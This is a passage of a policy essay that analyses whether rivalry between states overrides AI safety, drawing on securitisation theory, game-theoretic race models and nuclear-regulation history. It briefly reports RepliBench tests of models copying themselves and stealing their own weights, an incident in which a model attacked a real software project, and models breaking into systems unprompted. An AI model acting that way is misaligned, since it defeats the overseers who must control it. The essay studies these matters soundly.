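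Colin Gray, whose general theory of strategy came up earlier, was much more sceptical. Bauer summarises his paradox as the claim that arms control is possible only when states don't need it. In *House of Cards*, Gray used the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear negotiations from 1969 onwards to argue that arms agreements reflect relations between states but don't change them. In terms of the test, he predicts that competition will win whenever it seriously conflicts with safety, so agreements will survive only where the two aims coincide. NIPP (2026), an American think tank in the same tradition, adds that the rivals of the United States use arms control to gain advantages over it.

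To refute Gray's prediction, one would need an example of a state giving up a real advantage to a hostile rival for the sake of safety. Schelling's theory doesn't supply one, since it relies on interests that enemies share. But Gray seems too quick to treat agreements based on shared interests as unimportant. Such agreements can't show that safety takes priority over competition, because the two coincide, but they can still prevent a war. Even when hostile states share an interest, somebody has to notice it, draft terms and check compliance.

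### Locks on nuclear weapons

People sometimes cite the locks on American nuclear weapons as a case of a state helping its enemy to be safe. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, later called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Soldiers can't arm a locked weapon without a code, so a rogue officer or a thief can't easily use it. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, which meant the Soviet Union could learn of them.

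McNaughton made the idea of the locks public, along with the American view that it reduced the danger of accidental war, but he didn't give the Soviet Union the engineering. The United States also gave up little by disclosing the idea. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit America or its allies, so Americans had a selfish reason to want Soviet locks too. Keeping the designs secret also had a safety purpose, because detailed designs could help a thief defeat a lock, so the secrecy alone doesn't show that competition prevailed.

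A better example of conflict may have occurred within the United States. A lock makes a weapon safer but can delay a launch, and commanders care about readiness. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not cause delays. The Air Force denies that it ever used such a code. If Blair was right, this was a clear case of subordination, because commanders had the locks in place but made them ineffective.

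### Making something a security issue

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of securitisation. A speaker, usually a political leader, declares that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable, called the referent object, and claims the right to take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The issue becomes securitised only if the audience accepts the claim. For example, a technology minister might tell parliament that a rival's lead in AI threatens the nation's survival and ask for an exemption from testing laws. If parliament rejects the claim, the minister has tried to securitise AI and failed.

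The theory describes how people come to treat something as a threat and leaves open whether the threat is real. It generally favors returning issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them at normal speed, but it doesn't claim that every emergency is invented.

The policy effect of AI safety warnings depends heavily on the referent object, meaning what officials think is in danger. If they think loss of control threatens humanity, they have reason to restrain their own country's companies as well as foreign ones. If they accept the urgency but decide that a rival is endangering the nation, the same sense of emergency becomes a reason to exempt domestic companies from testing. A safety advocate who frightens a minister can't control which conclusion the minister draws.

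Securitisation is still different from absorption. A nuclear weapons inspector works deep inside the security apparatus but may have the power to stop a squadron from handling the weapons. Secrecy makes the conflict test harder to apply, however, because outsiders can't count disagreements that officials have classified.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. Zhao notes that the government made national security and criminal misuse central to its mission. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though its early plans had included work on harms to society. In the same announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

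The institute kept working on loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself, which suggests that its new name did not mean that only foreign adversaries and criminals mattered. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as obtaining computing power and stealing its own weights. The best model tested scored above 50 percent on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts. That July the institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October 2026, analyses a test in which one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project.

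Absorption is a poor description of what happened, because the research on loss of control continued under the institute's new name. The government did narrow the institute's remit, which shows that ministers can decide which harms it studies, and people mainly concerned about discrimination lost an ally.

It is harder to say whether the institute is subordinate. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so ministers were courting a company whose models the institute tests. The institute published its October 2026 analysis even though it could have embarrassed Anthropic. But Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident, and there is no sign that the company or a minister tried to stop the institute. A stronger test would be whether the institute published a finding that threatened a large British investment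 and that ministers wanted to suppress.

### The case for putting safety inside national strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat AI as a matter of national security. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper names three threats to a state: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes that states deter each other from destabilising AI projects, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

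They bring safety into this framework for a practical reason. A voluntary pause would be hard to verify and would require armed forces to give up the hacking skills and autonomy they most want. States already spend heavily on security, so a safety proposal that relies on their fear of each other may work where an appeal to restraint would fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues openly acknowledge that competition can undermine safety. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. If 10,000 copies of a capable AI researcher made progress ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. According to the paper, a state that starts such a process at full speed will probably lose control of it. But the state might also gain a lasting monopoly on power, so its leaders could accept a double-digit chance of disaster to avoid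 coming second. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times higher. If two states each took a 10 percent risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 percent.

This is a clear conflict between safety and competition, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to resolve it by changing the incentives. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees a rival rushing towards superintelligence threatens to sabotage the project, first through espionage and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. If the threat is credible, rushing no longer helps a state get ahead, and the two aims coincide.

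However, the threat of sabotage depends on how powerful a project is, not on how carefully its engineers work. The paper says that a rival's superintelligence endangers other states whether its makers lose control of it or keep control. A state that has tested its system thoroughly may therefore face sabotage just as a careless one would. Deterrence might slow the race to build the most powerful systems, but it gives nobody much reason to fix the hospital model.

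*America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) makes safety part of a more openly competitive plan. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, Mahmood keeps "AI dominance" as the guiding aim and rejects what he calls "safetyism". Yet he wants independent government testing of frontier models and contingency plans for AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, and he warns that large-scale malfunctions will become more likely as people use AI agents in riskier settings. He estimates that models anyone can download catch up with the frontier in three months on average, which leaves defenders little time after a dangerous capability appears.

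Much of this is safety work, and it may win support from politicians who would reject the same tests under another name. But Mahmood doesn't say what should happen if a test shows that an American model is too dangerous to release, but releasing it would serve American dominance. The Trump policy he quotes seeks dominance "in order to" promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. An official could therefore argue that a particular release would win the race but defeat its purpose, though others in government might not listen.

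### The case that security weakens safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think that the competitive framing has already lowered standards. Their argument begins with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop such thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War. He cared about national power and supported Truman's decision to use the bomb, but he thought that in a democracy the engineer should measure the risk and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

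According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and some AI safety organisations now both measure the risk of AI systems, using tests of their own design, and decide that it is acceptable, citing a supposed arms race with China. Terms such as "safety case" make this look more rigorous than it is. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A general test of a model's abilities can't show this, because it doesn't assess the model in a particular use.

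Their table of safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate safety functions, suggests how far apart the two approaches are. Level 1 allows a function to fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, level 2 between 0.1 and 1 percent, and level 4 no more than 0.01 percent. If the hospital counts leaving the monitoring software on as a safety function, the unpatched model is level 1 at best, because it failed in 1.5 percent of its runs. The engineers have 200 clean runs of the patched model. They would need about 300 to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, as level 2 requires, and about 30,000 for level 4.

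Khlaaf and West also argue that lower standards harm security itself. Commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems, since an attacker may reach the armed forces by tampering with a civilian product's training data or parameters. Unreliable systems could also lead commanders into mistakes. If so, safety and national strength coincide in many cases where officials see a conflict. This is a useful argument to make to a general, but it protects safety only as long as safety helps to win. Their other argument, that the public should decide what risks it bears, doesn't have this limitation.

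Starr's example supports Khlaaf and West less than it first appears to. His limit was for nuclear power, and delaying a power station did not help the Soviet Union build better nuclear weapons. The example shows that a country in an arms race can hold a civilian industry to a strict standard, but AI companies build the same model for hospitals and armies. Khlaaf and West also dismissed concern about uncontrolled AI as speculative. That position is harder to defend now, because in 2026 models broke into real systems during tests without being told to.

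The policy writer Anton Leicht made a different objection in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025. Many people in AI policy were treating a national security takeover of AI as inevitable, and he worried that by preparing for it they would bring it about. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan and his co-authors, for any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial circles to the national security apparatus. At the time he saw little sign of such a shift. Defence contracts for AI were small, and when Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked mostly about civilian benefits.

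Leicht thought that several groups had reasons to encourage the prediction. Leading AI companies could use close ties with government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors could sell more. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic weapon safer. These motives are a reason to check the prediction, though they don't show that it was wrong. Leicht also warned that secrecy would let officials dismiss outside experts, who can't argue about evidence they haven't seen, and that the change would be very hard to reverse.

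By mid-2026, Leicht had concluded in *Locked Down* that the American government would keep tightening its control over frontier models anyway, and he accepted that some of the risks were real security risks. In his account, the models became dangerous and officials noticed. He describes the Treasury secretary getting involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks, and essays on grand strategy probably had little to do with that. This is a simpler explanation than a self-fulfilling prophecy, but both causes could have been at work, and the sequence of events can't separate them.

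Leicht no longer tries to keep the security agencies out, but wants to prevent them from becoming the only ones who know about the models. He would keep civilian agencies involved, have Congress pass a law soon, and give independent evaluators a formal role. If outside evaluators are better at testing models than the NSA, he argues, the government will find it harder to claim that only its intelligence agencies can do it. But the evaluators need access to the models, and an intelligence agency that controls access could keep better evaluators out, then cite their lack of information as a reason not to trust them.

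## The argument that competition must override safety

Leicht's proposals assume that it matters who tests the models. A more pessimistic view is that it hardly matters, because rivalry between states will override safety whoever does the testing. The argument goes like this:

1. States care about their position relative to their rivals, as well as about how well off they are.
2. Safety work costs speed.
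3. A lead in advanced AI will bring a decisive advantage.
4. No authority can make every state hold back.
5. So each state will cut safety work to the minimum, even if all of them would prefer a world in which nobody did.

Even a state that cared only about winning would want the safety tests that keep customers from leaving. If the argument is right, states will keep those tests and drop the rest, so safety work will continue only where it happens to help them compete.

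Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they leave out the risk of disaster. A leader who thinks racing might destroy his own country has a selfish reason to slow down. Whether that reason outweighs the fear of losing depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is, and on what the rival does. Economists and philosophers have built models of the problem for this reason. The premises are also factual claims, and some can be checked without a model.

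### How much governments care about leading

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, collects official versions of the argument. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Xi Jinping told China's leaders in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which means winning first and dealing with the risks afterwards.

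Governments' actions are less consistent. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, which fits the race argument. But it kept security assessments and a duty to uphold "core socialist values", and according to Abiri the assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. The Chinese government thus delayed one of its leading AI companies for the sake of political control. This is limited evidence about safety, because the delay served censorship and affected a consumer chatbot rather than a weapon. Still, a government that gives up speed for censorship could also give it up for safety if it cared enough.

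### Whether a lead lasts

A lead is decisive only if it lasts or the leader uses it to do something irreversible. Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Researchers publish their ideas and change jobs, and the cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years.

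These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and they may exaggerate the convergence. When two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores are close even if one is much better at harder work. But Mahmood more recently estimated that downloadable models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, which also suggests that leads are short.

Short leads make racing less valuable, but they also make delay harder for leaders to accept. A country that skips its tests to stay ahead may gain only three months of superiority, but a country with a three-month lead that spends ten weeks retraining a model has used up most of it. The value of the lead depends on what a country could do in those three months. Selling more hospital software wouldn't be decisive. Using AI to speed up AI research might be, because a small lead could then grow, and test scores from 2024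 can't rule this out. Abiri's main answer is that a mistake at that stage would be irreversible. That is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the lead would be worthless.

### Whether safety costs speed

Abiri also argues that well-designed rules cause little delay and sometimes save time. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992. In Britain, financial companies that joined the regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, got their authorisations 40 percent faster than usual. IBM more than halved the time it needs to clear data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data comes from.

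These examples show that a good regulator is faster than a bad one, but not that it is faster than no regulator, which is the comparison a company makes when it thinks about skipping a test. Ten months is also a long time for an AI developer with a three-month lead. Abiri presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but its questions to investors were about the market for digital assets. He accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

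Some safety work delays a release more than others. Recording incidents after a release causes almost no delay. Testing a model while other staff prepare the launch takes people and computing power, but may not move the date. Retraining the hospital model takes ten weeks. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI gets cheaper, people's capacity to check its work will become the scarce resource, which will give companies that can check reliably a competitive advantage. They also expect companies to find it profitable to deploy unchecked systems and leave the risk to society. Both could happen, because customers will pay for checks that protect them but have less reason to pay for checks that protect others. Competing companies are therefore most likely to skip slow repairs, as well as checks that protect people who aren't their customers.

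### Whether coming first brings security

Even if a lead in AI would last and safety work would shorten it, racing might still make a country less secure. Abiri argues that in each of three periods, deregulation removes the country's defences, while theft, copying and open release soon give its enemies the new capabilities. Within about a year, the main dangers are cyberattacks and convincing fakes, and the defences include labelling rules and legal liability. Over one to three years, he worries about AI helping with biological weapons, which governments can hinder by testing models and screening DNA orders. After that, the danger is systems that nobody fully controls.

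This is a strong argument for rules against misuse at home, because a country that screens DNA orders protects its own people whatever its rival does. It is a weaker argument for rules to prevent loss of control. If American companies test their systems carefully and Chinese companies don't, Americans are still exposed to the Chinese systems. Abiri mostly compares a world with safeguards to a world without them. A defender of racing assumes the rival has already dropped its safeguards, and asks whether it helps to be the only country that keeps them.

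No authority can make both countries keep their agreements. By Abiri's count, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 contained one binding commitment, to meet again. But Schelling argued that enemies can restrain themselves without such an authority when they share an interest in avoiding disaster. Researchers use the models to try to work out when they will.

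### The original race model

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

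If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 nobody minds who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is greater than 1.

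Even the original race model doesn't support the claim that competition always drives safety to the minimum. In the model, safety depends partly on how much the teams hate losing to each other (enmity, e) and how much capability matters relative to the speed gained by cutting corners (μ). When both are set to 1, two teams each choose half of full safety (s = 0.5), and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. But if the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

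Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader who learns that the runner-up is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

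If enmity between teams makes the race riskier, sharing the prize should help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by developers to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.4 above the runner-up's, and enmity is e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that the teams value 80 percent as much as winning the money themselves, effective enmity falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. The leader then chooses s = 0.4/0.56 ≈ 0.72, and the risk drops to 28 percent.

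Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it. A superpower could keep the money without having to fight for it in court, as a company might.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

In the original model, e can't exceed 1, and at e = 1 a disaster is no worse than a rival's success. That is a strange assumption to make about countries, because a country that loses a race to an enemy still has its people, whereas a catastrophe might kill them.

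*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drops this restriction. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work, or to pause and make it safe. Their choice depends mainly on the gap between their capabilities, the winner's advantage W, and the harm C from losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both. On this scale, Armstrong and colleagues had in effect set C at zero.

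This example uses these payoffs with partly invented numbers. Two states are equally capable, so each wins half the time if both race or both pause. A racer beats a pauser 90 percent of the time. A racer's win leads to catastrophe 15 percent of the time, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, and a pauser's win is always safe.

If W = 1, the loser gets nothing. When the rival pauses, a state that also pauses can expect 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while a state that races can expect 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.765 − 0.135C. Racing is better if C is below 0.265/0.135, or about 2.

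Now suppose the rival races. A state that pauses can expect 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.15C = 0.1 − 0.135C. If it races too, it can expect 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C = 0.425 − 0.15C. Racing is better if C is below 0.325/0.015, or about 22.

So each state races regardless of what the other does if C is below about 2, and pauses regardless if C is above about 22. In between, it copies its rival. The two thresholds are far apart because pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 13.5 percent to zero if the rival is also pausing, but only from 15 percent to 13.5 percent if the rival is racing.

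With W = 0.5, the loser of a safe race gets half of what the winner gets. Against a pausing rival, pausing gives a state an expected 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and racing gives 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.815 − 0.135C, so pausing is better when C is above 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5. Against a racing rival, pausing gives 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C) = 0.4825 − 0.135C and racing gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15C = 0.6375 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above 0.155/0.015, or about 10.

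The same method shows how much the other assumptions matter:

| Assumptions | Races whatever the rival does if C is below | Pauses whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| W = 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| W = 0.1 | never | 1.3 |
| W = 1, but a racer beats a pauser only 60 percent of the time | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| W = 1, but a pauser's win still brings catastrophe 5 percent of the time | 3.2 | 33 |

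If safety measures slow development only a little, so that a racer beats a pauser only 60 percent of the time, racing almost disappears. But if a pause leaves some of the danger in place, racing becomes more attractive. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent gave disastrous outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. A government can't use a survey about the overall danger to estimate how much of it a pause would remove.

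C is easier to understand as a bet. When W = 1, a leader with C = 2 is indifferent between certain defeat and a gamble with a one in three chance of catastrophe and victory otherwise. Whatever the rival does, leaders race if they would accept worse odds than these to avoid defeat, and pause if they would refuse the gamble even at a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. Many people would probably fall in between, so their choice depends on what they expect the rival to do.

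How much trust they need also depends on C. At C = 3, a state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 67 percent. The threshold falls to 38 percent at C = 5 and 14 percent at C = 10. Two governments that agree the danger is serious can therefore be quite suspicious of each other and still both pause. But at C = 1 trust doesn't help, because each state does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will pause. Both race and expect 0.275 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had paused.

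Roussel and colleagues name four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, in "Preemption" both race, and in "Trust" they copy each other. In "Subversion", which requires one state to be well ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both did the same, racing again multiplies a state's odds of winning by nine, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 5 percent to 32. With a win worth W = 1 and a catastrophe a loss of C = 3, the laggard can expect 0.32 × (0.85 − 0.45) ≈ 0.13 from racing but only 0.05 from pausing, so it races. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, since it can expect about 0.53 from pausing and 0.36 from racing. The risk of catastrophe is then about 5 percent, compared with 15 if both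 had raced. A large lead can thus make it sensible for the leader to pause even though the laggard still races.

Roussel and colleagues think a mutual pause is becoming more plausible because people see the danger as more serious. They point to a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, to statements by leading scientists, and to government action such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order when he took office in 2025, and a pause depends on how serious the danger seems to the people who decide. They accept that competition still dominates.

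### Rivals who can watch each other

In both of these models, the players choose once. In reality, companies and governments can slow down, see what the other side is doing, and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, study this case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Their players are two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

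At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen that would permanently end both companies' profits. The further ahead the technology is, the greater the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) can become. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own technology improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β.

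The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a kind of average over the course of a race. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. Between that and (1 − g)α, they may either race or "pace", advancing together at the speed of safety research. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing is not. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research would therefore make the companies willing to slow down at much lower levels of danger, because they would give up less by waiting for it.

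When the hazard is low, both companies prefer racing to pacing because the growth is worth more to them than the risk. The public might disagree, because the companies ignore its losses. The companies are trapped only when the hazard is moderate, where both would prefer to pace but each will race if it expects the other to. When the hazard is high, even a leader whose rival never slows down gains by waiting for a while.

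The companies can enforce the slowdown themselves. Each keeps to the slower pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks away. This weakens the premise about authority more than anything in the single-choice models does, because the threat of a permanent race replaces an outside enforcer. But the threat works only if a company notices the breach in time.

AI companies often have better models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before anyone outside can observe a new capability. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds. Pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is high, but at middling hazard it survives only if the delay is short enough, and at low hazard it fails even with a short delay. Applied to the same example with a constant hazard, their formula gives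 a longest tolerable delay about seven times longer at a hazard of 0.9 than at 0.6.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing more about rivals' progress is dangerous. In their model, though, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. When companies can respond to each other over time, one that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. Repeated choices seem closer to how governments deal with each other for most of a race. Near the end, when one side is about to deploy a decisive system, they may have only one choice left to make.

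### When the rival is about to deploy

In the bleakest model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two players decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the mental work people can. If a player deploys, at a cost of I, the system works with probability π and is worth V. Otherwise it causes a disaster in which each player loses D. If the other player waits and gets nothing from a success, the deployer's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other player's is −(1 − π)D.

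The expected harm from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. If V = 50, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200, a player who deploys can expect 40 − 40 − 10 = −10 and a player who waits can expect −40, so deploying is better even though its expected payoff is negative. If the disaster were ten times worse, the figures would be −370 and −400, and deploying would still be better. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it gets larger as the disaster gets worse.

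This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth 0, which is better than −10. In the illustration with racing and pausing states, pausing while the other state raced reduced the risk a little, so a large enough C could still justify it. Here waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, so no disaster is large enough to justify it. The result fairly describes what leaders might do if they were certain that the rival would deploy tomorrow, but it doesn't show that they have reason to be certain.

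Tan limits the claim to a race that is already under way. He contrasts this situation with a model by RAND researchers in which states decide before the race starts, and restraint can hold if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. He also contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't launch either, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious.

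Confidence in one's own safety work makes the problem worse. If a player believes that its system has a probability π₁ of working safely and its rival's has a lower probability π₂, deploying first is worth an extra D(π₁ − π₂) to that player. With D = 200 and probabilities of 0.85 and 0.75, the extra value is 20. It grows with D, so greater danger gives the player a stronger reason to hurry. An institute that wants its own country to build the first well-controlled AI reasons this way. Its counterpart in a rival country may do the same, and they can't both be right about whose system is safer.

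Tan proposes remedies that change the payoffs. A player could post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the players as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be 2D, which in the example is 400, or eight times what the AI is worth. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, though a smaller deposit would still help. The winner could instead share the prize, and in the example the loser would have to receive 44 percent. Inspections would calm both sides while neither is close to deploying, but might set off a final sprint when one of them gets close. Between states, these remedies don't get around the lack of an authority, because someone has to hold the deposit, divide the prize or admit the inspectors.

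### What the models leave out

The models treat a state as a single person with a single estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues admit that this is a simplification, and note that an American party that wants to keep the presidency may favour short-term policies that are bad for the country. Officials within a government can also disagree, as the head of safety and the technology minister did in the invented case about how much the danger mattered. Using one value of C for the whole country assumes that this dispute has been settled. In practice, the value may depend on whether a safety body has access to the AI system, whether it can publish its findings, and whether anyone in the cabinet listens to it.

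Most of the models have two players. Adding players usually makes restraint harder, as in the original race model when the number of teams rises from two to five. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Tan expects the harm from a disaster to drop out of the calculation however many players there are.

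Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one of the two equal states in the illustration believes that C is 30 and the other believes it is 1, with W = 1. The worried state will pause and the unworried one will race, whatever the other does, and the unworried state will win 90 percent of the time. A state that wanted to pause would therefore have a strong reason to persuade its rival that the danger is real. The rival might well suspect a trick, and it could use the known weaknesses of AI testing as an excuse not to believe the evidence.

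Finally, most safety decisions have much lower stakes than the ones in these models. Selling the hospital system ten weeks early would not give a country global dominance, so its W is closer to 0.1 than to 1. At 0.1, each of the two states in the illustration pauses whenever the other does, even if C is zero. Someone could accept the race argument for superintelligence and still reject it for nearly everything a testing institute does in an ordinary year. Officials obscure this difference when they talk about "the AI race" as a single contest.

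The claim that competition must override safety is therefore too strong. It holds if the winner takes nearly everything, caution slows a state down a lot, and its leaders either think a catastrophe is not much worse than defeat or are sure that the rival will go ahead anyway. Otherwise, a selfish state may have good reason to pause.

But a pause of this kind would be a case of coincidence. Suppose W is 0.5 and a government puts C at 15. It pauses whatever its rival does, and its head of safety, who wanted a pause all along, doesn't need to overrule anyone. Then the government concludes from intelligence reports that the winner will take everything, and W rises to 1. The danger hasn't changed, but the government will now race if its rival does. For safety to be separate, the head of safety would have to be able to keep the pause in place, or at least tell the public that the danger hadn't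 changed.

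## How nuclear power and aviation separated safety from promotion

To keep a pause in place against a government's wishes, a head of safety needs legal powers, money and staff that the government can't easily take away. US nuclear and aviation officials acquired some of these over several decades. In both industries, the agency responsible for safety at first also had a duty to promote the industry, and in nuclear power that promotion was openly part of the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

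### One commission with three jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, now also had to promote commercial reactors and protect the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the present regulator, attributes the urgency of developing commercial nuclear power less to a need for electricity than to a fear of falling behind other countries. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". He thought countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won.

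The AEC's duties conflicted in 1956. A group of utilities wanted to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about this design than about the usual water-cooled kind. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be confident that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the review was still going on, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to attend the ceremony. On August 2 the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. One of the majority said that they wouldn't ordinarily do this before they were satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay "a very important program". Murray, the commissioner who had warned about the race, wanted to wait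 and voted against approval.

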